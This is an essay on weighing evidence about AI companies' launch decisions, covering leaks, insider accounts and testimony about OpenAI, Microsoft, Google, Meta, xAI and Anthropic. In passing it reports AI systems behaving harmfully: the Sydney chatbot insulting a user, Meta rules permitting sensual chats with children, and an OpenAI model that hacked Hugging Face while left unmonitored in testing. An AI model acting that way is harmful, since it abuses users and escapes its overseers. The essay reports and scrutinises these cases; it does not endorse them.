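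The dispute is about whether a hurried week of testing was enough. The article contains no test results that could settle this, and outsiders had none until August, when OpenAI published the model's system card. None of the people quoted alleged that OpenAI had skipped a test, and employees had generally expected the model to pass. They mostly complained that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought the first time it was used on a major release.

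The fallback plan supports both sides. If leaders had prepared for a bad result, they were not ignoring the tests. But under the plan, OpenAI would still have launched an older version in May if the newest one had failed. Only the anonymous representative described the plan, so a message from April that mentioned it would be valuable corroboration.

The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024), published on July 12, retold the Post's story but left out the fallback plan and the claim that a week was sufficient, which made the company's defence look weaker. It also described the Post's "three people familiar with the matter" as "members of the safety team", which the Post had not said they were. This made the sources seem better placed to know what had happened.

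### From months to days

On April 10, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had been getting "just days" for evaluations that would normally take "several months". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. It also quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless", and mentions researchers who said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

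The eight testers are a strong source for the main claim because they know first-hand how long they had. The comparison with the past is weaker because it relies on a single launch, GPT-4, whose six months of testing may have been unusual. The Post's report also shows that OpenAI had cut at least one set of tests to a week by May 2024, so the change was less recent than some readers may have supposed.

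The Financial Times's sources complained about resources as well as time, and ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025) summarises them as saying that testing had become less thorough. Less time alone wouldn't have to mean less testing, since a company can automate tests or run more of them at once.

OpenAI published an updated Preparedness Framework five days after the Financial Times article. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the article, a spokesperson referred it to the framework and did not say the article's figures were wrong. The framework favours automated tests, so OpenAI was in effect arguing that quicker testing could be adequate.

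METR reported in its published evaluations that it had only brief access to GPT-4.5 and o3, which supports the testers' account. Unlike the eight people, METR made these statements under its own name. However, its staff may have been among the outside testers who spoke to the newspaper, so its statements may not be fully independent.

The many articles that repeated the story add no evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* both rely on the Financial Times. ChainCatcher mistook the length of the earlier tests for the date of the change, contrasting the few days that testers now had with the situation "a few months ago".

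### Reports about xAI, Meta and Anthropic

Among the 2026 reports on other companies' release decisions, The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* has the best sourcing. It investigates xAI, whose chatbot Grok caused an international scandal by making sexualised images of real people, including children. It reports that in spring 2025 xAI asked employees to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and other disturbing material. The reporters obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. According to Knobloch's *Media report*, the investigation drew on half a dozen former employees in total, plus documents.

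The waiver is good evidence that xAI was preparing for sexual content months before the scandal, but it doesn't show who decided which images Grok would be allowed to make. Dodds reports in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that insiders blamed the very top of the company and Musk's wish to corner the market in lewd AI. That claim depends much more on the former employees' word than the claim about the waiver does, and the waiver doesn't show whether any of them heard Musk give the order.

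In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed a model codenamed Avocado from that month to at least May. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* attributes this to three people familiar with the matter, who said the model had trailed the leading systems in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing. Reuters had its own source, who placed the model's performance between that of two generations of Google's Gemini. Its report is therefore more useful than a repetition of the Times's, though its source could have been one of the same three people. A Meta spokesman quoted in The American Bazaar did not deny the delay and said the company was excited for people to see its work. Meta apparently held the model back because it was not competitive enough, and nothing in these accounts suggests that safety played a part.

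Reports about Anthropic often feature named insiders. According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, Bloomberg's account of Claude Mythos Preview opens with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher Anthropic pays to attack its models, trying the model during a wedding in Bali. TIME reported that Anthropic held up Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in February 2025 after a trial suggested it could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room* retells the scene in which five staff members turned a hotel bed on its side to make a desk and studied the results for hours.

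If TIME's account is right, Anthropic moved a launch date because of an uncertain result. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o was designed to avoid such a change. But stories like this make the company look good, and employees can tell them without fear for their jobs, so they need the same scrutiny as complaints. A message from February 2025 giving the original date would be a good check.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) has the most sources of these reports but is one of the least specific. It cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described arguments over whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and keep them for internal use, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The article doesn't identify a launch, a date or a person who would decide. It is decent evidence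 of widespread worry but contains little information about how either company made any particular decision.

Neither company denied the debates. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

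### Microsoft's test in India

On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. The chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." A customer service representative did not seem to understand the complaint.

The post attracted attention only in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine and users saw similar behaviour. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, found the post and wrote about it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled the new Bing's. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of Bing's chatbot and said it had been testing the feature in India since late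 2020, using "earlier models".

Semafor reported that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had claimed there was "literally zero negative feedback of this type" from the early tests. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Nothing published at that stage connected the test with GPT-4 or the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint body that was supposed to review OpenAI's models before release. Kokotajlo made that connection in June 2024, when he told Roose that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022. He had heard that Microsoft did so without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the tests.

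Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed itself. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found a small "flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

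Later accounts got the date of that reversal wrong. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft confirmed the test only after the New Yorker's article of April 2026. But a copy of Roose's article that a blogger posted in June 2024 already includes Microsoft's confirmation, so the company confirmed the test that month, at most weeks after denying it.

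Accounts also differ on the model:

| Who, and when | Which model |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2023 | "Earlier models", not named |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | An unreleased version of GPT-4, as some employees believed |
| Microsoft's first reply, June 2024 | No OpenAI model at all |
| Microsoft's second reply, June 2024 | An early version of what became GPT-4 |
| The New Yorker, April 2026 | An early version of ChatGPT |
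| Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, May 2026 | A version of GPT-4 |

Microsoft's second reply is the best evidence, because the company ran the test, had looked into it again, and was admitting something embarrassing. The New Yorker's wording is imprecise, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with an older model. According to a news report copied by Sarkari Forms, a witness in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described a dispute over the launch of GPT-4 Turbo "in India". But GPT-4 Turbo came out a year after the Indian test, and in Piedmont Exedra's coverage of the same day in court, the allegation about that model does not involve India. The report copied by Sarkari Forms apparently merged two separate episodes.

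The forum post shows that the chatbot was misbehaving in India in November 2022, but not whether GPT-4 or an older model wrote the replies insulting Gupta. Microsoft had been running Sydney on older models for two years, and the GPT-4 trial was small and used the new model for only some results.

Microsoft probably broke the board's rules. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021 and describes them as reviewing models before their first release or use in a product. This account is also hard to reconcile with Shaw's first statement that a "predecessor" of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. The later approval suggests that the board thought the tests needed its consent. The wording of the board's rules in 2022 would show whether Microsoft broke them.

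OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by accident. Altman did not tell them about it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. The New Yorker reported that an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India.

Campbell testified about the test in May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She confirmed that Microsoft had used the model before the DSB evaluated it. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. Her remark about the risk is more believable because it went against the side that called her as a witness, Musk's lawyers. Her account of the missing review is sworn but may not be independent, because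 she could have learned of it from colleagues or from the news, since Microsoft had confirmed it two years earlier.

Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but Shaw's statement covered only the model and the missing review. The board's later approval could mean that it looked into the complaints and was satisfied, or that it approved something it could no longer stop.

The case shows that a firm denial can be wrong. Shaw denied a specific fact on the record, and he worked for the company that had run the test. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but he was right about the model and the review. Shaw may well have believed his first answer, because a spokesman at a company of Microsoft's size depends on what the product teams tell him.

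### Motives, habits and corrections

Many insiders have reasons to make a company look bad. Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, Campbell left after it dissolved her team, and the Post's sources on xAI were former employees. Such sources are hard to avoid, because the people who lost an argument about safety often know best what was said in it. A grievance is more reason to doubt how a source characterizes events than to doubt a date or whether a party took place, since colleagues could easily contradict a false claim about either.

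Some sources also work for competitors. The New Yorker drew on notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Readers could take his position into account because they knew the notes were his. When a report identifies a source only as "a former employee", readers can't tell whether that person has since joined a rival.

Reporters and editors like conflict, and a launch for which everyone had enough time and agreed with the result is not much of a story. Axios ran Mills's article under a headline about models "too powerful to ever release", although some of her sources thought the problems could be fixed. Mowshowitz found the New Yorker's profile mostly fair but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

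Newspapers have safeguards against these biases. They risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations if they invent or distort, and the better reports include facts that weaken their own case. The Post printed the fallback plan and the employees' expectation that GPT-4o would pass. The Times updated its article when Microsoft changed its answer, but the version that the NZ Herald published still has Microsoft's denial without the update.

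The company's reply is also a safeguard, and its failure to dispute a claim can be more informative than a denial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of detailed claims by insiders are true, and that companies deny 60% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones. A denial then lowers the chance that a claim is true from 70% to about 60%, while a reply without a denial raises it to about 95%. Held said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but did not dispute that the tests lasted a single week, so on the length of the tests this was a reply without a denial.

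Reporters write about some companies more than others, and none of these safeguards corrects for that. OpenAI has the best-known product, many former employees who talk, and a boardroom fight that made old complaints public. One current and one former Google DeepMind employee signed the open letter that Kokotajlo helped organise in 2024, and the other signatories Roose described came from OpenAI. Google DeepMind hardly appears in such stories, perhaps because its staff have less to complain about or only because they are less willing to talk to reporters.

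## Leaked internal documents

A leaked document is an internal company text that reaches outsiders without the company's permission. Usually an employee gives it to a reporter, as probably happened with xAI's waiver, but companies also expose files by accident. Because employees write these documents for colleagues, often before a launch, the documents can contain information that a postmortem leaves out.

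When a lawsuit forces a company to hand over documents, by contrast, the company knows exactly which pages the other side has. Someone whose memo leaks can also decline to comment, while someone whose memo is handed over in a lawsuit may have to answer questions about it under oath, as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, did about his memos to the board.

Newspapers seldom print a leaked text in full. Reporters may quote a few lines or only repeat what someone who read it told them, which matters when a dispute depends on exact wording. In June 2026, two people told The Information, a technology news site, that Sam Altman had announced a limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at a staff meeting and explained that the federal government had asked for it. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks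 OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to security concerns. A company can refuse a request, but a government that approves each customer has real authority over the release. The quoted words don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had gone ahead without approval.

### Checking a leaked text

The easiest way to authenticate a document is to ask the company, which often confirms it. Reporters can also look for a second copy from another source or ask an expert to examine the file. When Fortune obtained a draft announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in March 2026, two security researchers had located the material separately. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes the draft as structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date. A forger could imitate that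 format but would have found it much harder to plant the file in Anthropic's publishing system. Anthropic then acknowledged the draft.

An authentic document can still mislead if part of it is missing. Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which Reuters obtained in 2025, run to more than 200 pages, and the news reports quote only a small part. The quoted text includes a caveat that the responses the rules allow are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Without it, readers could have assumed that Meta wanted its chatbots to give those responses.

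It also matters whether the company ever used the text. In Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz, who broke the Meta story, called the rules an "operational document" that staff and contractors consulted when training the model. Anthropic, by contrast, described its leaked files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". That is plausible, because The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports two versions of the announcement, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara.

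The author's job and intended readers affect what a document can prove. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* describes a memo by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, about priorities for selling to businesses. Her enthusiasm for the model is good evidence of what OpenAI hoped to sell, but not of whether the model had passed its safety tests. The intended reader may also never have seen a document. Reuters found briefing notes on advertising fraud that staff had prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but could not determine whether he had seen them.

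The dates of leaked documents also matter. In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. The email shows how one executive thought about speed, but it can't have influenced the hurried launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which happened in February.

### Google's risk review of Bard

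Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users on March 21, 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In April, The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reported that two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group had reviewed Bard's risks and recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, the group's director, then removed the recommendation and played down how severe the risks were.

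Gennai gave the newspaper a different account. She wrote that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms".

Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that Gennai had "overruled" the evaluation. She replied that the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged a limited experimental launch appropriate.

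Both newspapers had internal Google documents, but neither quoted from the review, and both attributed their accounts of it to people familiar with the matter. The public therefore has only a paraphrase of the most important document in the case. The newspapers may have relied on the same people. Still, both sides agree that Gennai changed the text, and her explanation of why a recommendation didn't belong there nearly confirms that she removed one.

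Suppose someone now leaked the review as the two employees submitted it, together with Gennai's version. This would settle some of the dispute but not all of it:

| Disputed point | Account of the newspapers' sources | Gennai's account | What the two versions could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | She removed it | Reviewers were not supposed to make one | Whether she removed it, but not whether they were entitled to make it |
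| The risks | She made them look less severe | She corrected errors and added risks | Most of the answer |
| The launch decision | She overruled her reviewers | Senior leaders decided | Very little |

Whether Gennai overrode the reviewers depends on Google's review rules in March 2023. She did if reviewers had the power to block a launch, but if their job was only to list risks, she deleted advice they had not been asked to give. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for some cloud products and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. If so, the reviewers probably had no power to stop Bard, which supports Gennai's account.

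If senior leaders decided on the basis of Gennai's version, they may not have known that the people who had studied Bard's risks opposed the launch. In that case, Gennai would have had some real authority over the result. But the leaders may have known about the objections. In February an employee had posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people had viewed it. Minutes of the leaders' meeting, or the email with which Gennai sent them her analysis, would be better evidence of who was in charge than the review.

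Other evidence suggests that the leaders had already decided what to do. After ChatGPT came out, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met with executives on a council that reviews advanced technology. The Times reviewed a recording in which Gennai later described the meeting to her staff. By her account, Walker told the executives that AI was "the company priority", asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." He also told them that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard for a release. Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. The recording is excellent evidence of what Gennai told her staff, but it is second-hand evidence of what Walker said. It is good evidence of Pichai's wishes only if Walker and Gennai both reported them accurately.

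Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later said at the US government's antitrust trial against the company that Google had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* accused Google of trying to rewrite history. Her statement could still be literally true, because Google may have been hurrying because of OpenAI. According to Bloomberg, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared but two months before Microsoft unveiled its chatbot.

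### Meta's rules for chatbots

The evidence about Meta's rules is much better, because reporters had the document. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the August 14, 2025 reports on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". These standards set out which responses staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, false medical information, and arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They helped determine which safeguards Meta's chatbots were released with, but not whether Meta released them.

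According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them that month. Meta had not changed the provisions on false information or on romantic roleplay with adults. It declined to give Reuters the updated document, so outsiders could not verify the deletions.

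Such a list of approvals is rare. Other companies usually write only "we", but Meta's document lists specific departments as having approved a specific text, and it identifies one approver by a post that only one person could hold. The document was also written for people who needed to know whether the rules were binding. An author might have exaggerated how widely colleagues supported the rules, but falsely listing the legal department would have been risky because its lawyers could read the document. The list is therefore strong evidence that Meta formally approved the standards.

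The list doesn't show how carefully anyone read the rules. A lawyer could have checked the pages on defamation and skipped those on roleplay. Someone may have objected to the passages about children and been overruled, or all the departments may have approved them without discussion. The list also doesn't show which version they approved. TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* quotes Stone as saying that "erroneous and incorrect notes and annotations" had been added to the underlying document. If someone added them after the approvals, the lawyers and the ethicist may never have seen the worst lines. Meta presumably has a dated edit history that would show when the notes were added.

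Horwitz's description weakens Meta's explanation. He told Hendrix that the document was "crystal clear", and he described an entry with a sample message from a child, an acceptable reply and a reason for accepting it, which is more than a stray comment in the margin. Even if nobody senior had approved the entry, a contractor who consulted the document would have had no reason to ignore it. Meta's account could clear the approvers of responsibility but make the company's control over its own rules look worse.

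Part of the missing discussion emerged five months later through a lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal documents filed by New Mexico's attorney general in a case against Meta. They indicate that Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to chatbot companions even though safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. The state had obtained emails and messages through discovery (LexisNexis, same title). An employee wrote in a summary of a February 20, 2024 meeting that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions and a narrative based on "choice and non-censorship" (Ground News, same title).

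Reuters did not name Zuckerberg among the approvers in August, though the chief executive may have had more real authority than any of the lawyers, policy staff and engineers it listed. Relying on that list alone could therefore mislead readers about who was in charge. The court documents are consistent with the accounts of two people familiar with the chatbots' development, who told Reuters in 2025 that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious with digital companions. This agreement makes the accounts considerably more credible because the employees spoke before the state's filing became public. But who may use a companion and what it may say are separate decisions, and the meeting summary doesn't show that Zuckerberg knew about the passages Meta later deleted. Stone called the state's portrayal inaccurate and based on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's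 *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

### Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos

The leak of Anthropic's announcement in March 2026 is unusual because no leaker, such as an aggrieved employee, chose which files to expose. Anthropic's website software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and staff apparently forgot to do so. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible, many of them discarded images and banners. Fortune still chose which files to write about.

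In the draft, Anthropic wrote that Mythos was far ahead of any other model in cybersecurity and that it planned to release the model first to a small group of organisations, for cyber defence. On April 7, 12 days after Fortune's report, Anthropic announced more or less that plan. The company therefore did not invent its safety explanation in April to justify a release it had already limited for other reasons. But the draft also describes the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so safety may not have been the only reason, even in March.

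An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune on March 26 that "early access customers" were already testing Mythos. The date when outsiders first had access is disputed, but this statement puts it at least 12 days before Anthropic published the system card.

Although the draft leaked, it is public relations material written for customers and journalists, so it is no more candid than a finished announcement. It doesn't show whether anyone argued for a wider or narrower release, or who chose the plan.

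### What leakers choose and what staff don't write down

In most leaks, someone chose which pages to release, usually to show that something is wrong. Google asked employees to try Bard before launching it. Bloomberg saw screenshots in which one employee called it "a pathological liar" and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Almost any large test produces some complaints this serious.

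Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees post 1,000 comments about a new model, of which 400 are scathing if the model is dangerous and 20 if it is ordinary. A leaker who passes on the ten harshest gives reporters much the same material either way. If leaks are equally likely in both cases, those ten barely help distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one (their likelihood ratio is close to 1), whereas the full set would be nearly decisive. The message that nearly 7,000 Google employees viewed is better evidence than the screenshots because many of them agreed with it, although Bloomberg doesn't report how many disagreed.

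Companies often respond that leaked documents are selective. Stone said the documents on advertising fraud gave "a selective view". The objection is fair, but it carries less weight when only the company can supply the missing context. The company usually has the remaining pages and could publish some of them, though it may have good reasons not to. Meta, for example, may have kept its chatbot rules private to avoid helping people get around them.

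Important decisions may also leave little written record. According to an internal document on Chinese advertisers, Meta asked an anti-fraud team to pause its work after "follow-up from Zuck". Reuters could not find out what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said Zuckerberg had not ordered the team to disband and had told staff to redouble their efforts against fraud. Another document recorded that Meta's leadership had changed its mind about verifying all advertisers, without giving a reason. Neither document concerns an AI launch, but a launch approved in conversation would leave the same kind of gap in the record.

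Staff who expect leaks write less. Bloomberg reported that Google had curtailed mailing lists and internal channels where employees used to voice doubts. Google said it aimed to reduce toxicity, while several employees saw the new rules as a way of policing speech. When employees put fewer objections in writing, fewer can leak. A company whose staff argue freely in large chat groups can therefore look more reckless than one whose staff raise objections by phone. Some employees, however, may write more because they want proof that they objected.

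Despite these biases, a document written before a launch is free of hindsight. Google's two reviewers judged Bard unready before the public had used it. The people who described the review to the Times did so after the launch, which may have affected how they remembered the review. The original text would show how strongly the reviewers worded their warning.

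## Testimony to Congress and public statements by former staff

Most people who leak documents or talk to reporters stay anonymous, but a smaller number of former employees and directors have criticised AI companies under their own names in hearings, open letters and resignation posts. Readers can check what jobs these critics held and when they left, and so judge which launches they could have seen from the inside.

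### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned four former insiders. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023. William Saunders had researched how to understand and control AI systems at OpenAI for three years before resigning in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta.

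*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) argues that competition and the need for investment push even well-meaning companies to hurry. At some companies, Toner wrote, the launch date determines how much safety work can be "crammed in beforehand". She argued that the launch should instead wait until the model meets a clear safety standard. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) credits OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities but states that the company "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

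Neither Toner nor Saunders named a launch decision, or a person who made one, in their written testimony. Toner didn't say which companies she meant, and she called the result "unsurprising" given the pressures, so her claim is partly an inference from incentives. Saunders wrote "repeatedly", which implies several occasions, but he listed none. The testimony is decent evidence that OpenAI had strong incentives to rush, but much weaker evidence that it rushed any particular model.

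In the full exchange published in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked Toner what had taught her that internal guardrails are fragile. She said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). She also said OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and that people inside OpenAI had raised concerns about whether the company could fully keep its safety commitments.

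Toner presented both examples as publicly reported. She had little choice with GPT-4o, because she had left the board six months earlier. She was a director during the Indian test and may know more about it than she said, but she told the senators she had confidentiality obligations.

Saunders had been more specific about India outside the hearing. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to California's leaders that August, he and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the deployment of GPT-4 there was "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They did not mention that Microsoft had run the test. For evidence they linked to the New York Times article of June 2024, in which Kokotajlo had made the allegation. The article, the letter and Toner's answer all rest mostly on Kokotajlo's second-hand account, so they are not three independent sources.

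At the hearing, Saunders described how launches get rushed but did not name one that was. He said OpenAI would start telling customers a release date and only then decide how much safety work to do, a decision partly shaped by office politics. This closely matches the Washington Post's account of GPT-4o. But Saunders had left three months before that launch, so he was either describing earlier launches or repeating what he had heard, and no senator asked him which.

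| Statement | What the witness could have seen | What is inference or hearsay |
|---|---|---|
| Toner: launch dates limit safety work in some companies | Board business at OpenAI until November 2023 | Practice at other companies |
| Toner: Microsoft skipped the DSB in India | What OpenAI's board learned about the test | The details she took from public reporting |
| Toner: staff had concerns about the GPT-4o launch | Nothing from inside the company | All of it |
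| Saunders: OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigor | Tests and deadlines during his three years | What leaders cared about most |
| Saunders: OpenAI set dates first and safety work afterwards | Deadlines that he and his colleagues faced | Whether leaders would have moved a date after a bad result |
| Saunders: hundreds of staff could have stolen GPT-4 | Security flaws that he could have used himself | How many others could have used them |

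Some of the testimony supported OpenAI's account of its testing. Senator Josh Hawley read a statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI tests extensively and consults outside experts before releasing any new system, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She replied that one could accurately describe the company that way, but that the real questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. Her answer is good evidence that OpenAI tested its models before release, because she had voted to remove Altman as chief executive and had no obvious reason to defend him.

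### How far an oath helps

Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses. A sworn witness who tells a material lie commits perjury, and a separate federal law makes it a crime to lie in a congressional committee's investigation even without an oath. Either offence can bring up to five years in prison. Honest mistakes are not crimes, and in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads.

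The laws against lying to Congress give more reason to trust specific statements than general ones. If Saunders had invented the security flaws, former colleagues could have contradicted him and a prosecutor could have tried to prove that he lied. His claim that OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigor is a judgment, so proving that he lied about it would be nearly impossible.

OpenAI also had no chance to cross-examine the witnesses. In a lawsuit, its lawyers could have asked Saunders to name each rushed launch, the test it affected and the person who refused more time. At the hearing only senators asked questions, in five-minute rounds, and several used their time to ask about deepfakes, journalism or privacy. Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the questioning, were promoting their own plan to regulate AI. The witnesses largely supported it, so the two senators had little reason to look for weak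 points in their testimony. Toner has since given a sworn deposition.

### What OpenAI told Congress

The Post's report on GPT-4o had already prompted questions from Congress. On July 22, 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Altman twelve questions, including whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, whether it let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it would give government agencies early access to its next major model. They did not ask who had approved GPT-4o or who could have stopped it.

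OpenAI answered on July 31 in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that the 20% promise covered computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023, applied over several years, and had always been meant for safety work across the company. According to a follow-up letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024), he also described an anonymous hotline, opened in March 2024, and a staff handbook that forbids retaliation and allows reports to any government agency.

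The senators asked OpenAI whether it would give up other ways of punishing critics, such as excluding them from tender offers, the organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI avoided the question. It replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but a former employee who keeps shares and can't sell them still has a reason to stay quiet.

Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a flowchart of its safety review, showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule the veto, and for a list of every occasion on which a product had bypassed safety protocols. Schatz and his colleagues had not asked for either. A truthful reply would be among the best evidence about who holds real authority at OpenAI, but the company does not appear to have published one. Companies don't have to answer letters from individual members of Congress, whereas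 a committee can issue a subpoena. The law on false statements also may not cover replies to such letters, because it applies to investigations by committees and other official bodies of Congress.

On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about OpenAI's security incidents. In the lawmakers' account, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. This was months before an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

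The lawmakers took that account from the New York Times, so their letter does not corroborate it. But they added from their own files that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated August 31, had not mentioned the warnings. In that earlier letter, Casar had asked whether OpenAI left models unmonitored by default during evaluations. The warnings were plainly relevant to his question, though OpenAI may have had legal reasons to leave them out.

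### Exit agreements and silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave former staff a strong reason to stay silent. Kokotajlo had risked his shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company, and Saunders testified that every departing employee faced the same choice. Those who signed also could not reveal that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

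After Vox published the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause but should have. That month, the company told current and former staff it was voiding the agreements, and it wrote to them again in July. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to Warren and Trahan, the whistleblowers alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. In a letter to Altman, Senator Charles Grassley asked how many employees had requested such consent and how often OpenAI had given it (Grassley, 2024).

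Suppose, hypothetically, that ten former employees know a launch was rushed, and each independently has a 10% chance of saying so in public. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If an agreement like this cuts each person's chance of speaking to 1%, the chance that all ten stay silent rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. Silence is then almost as likely after a rushed launch as after a careful one, so the lack of complaints from former staff about OpenAI's launches before May 2024 is very weak evidence that those launches were careful.

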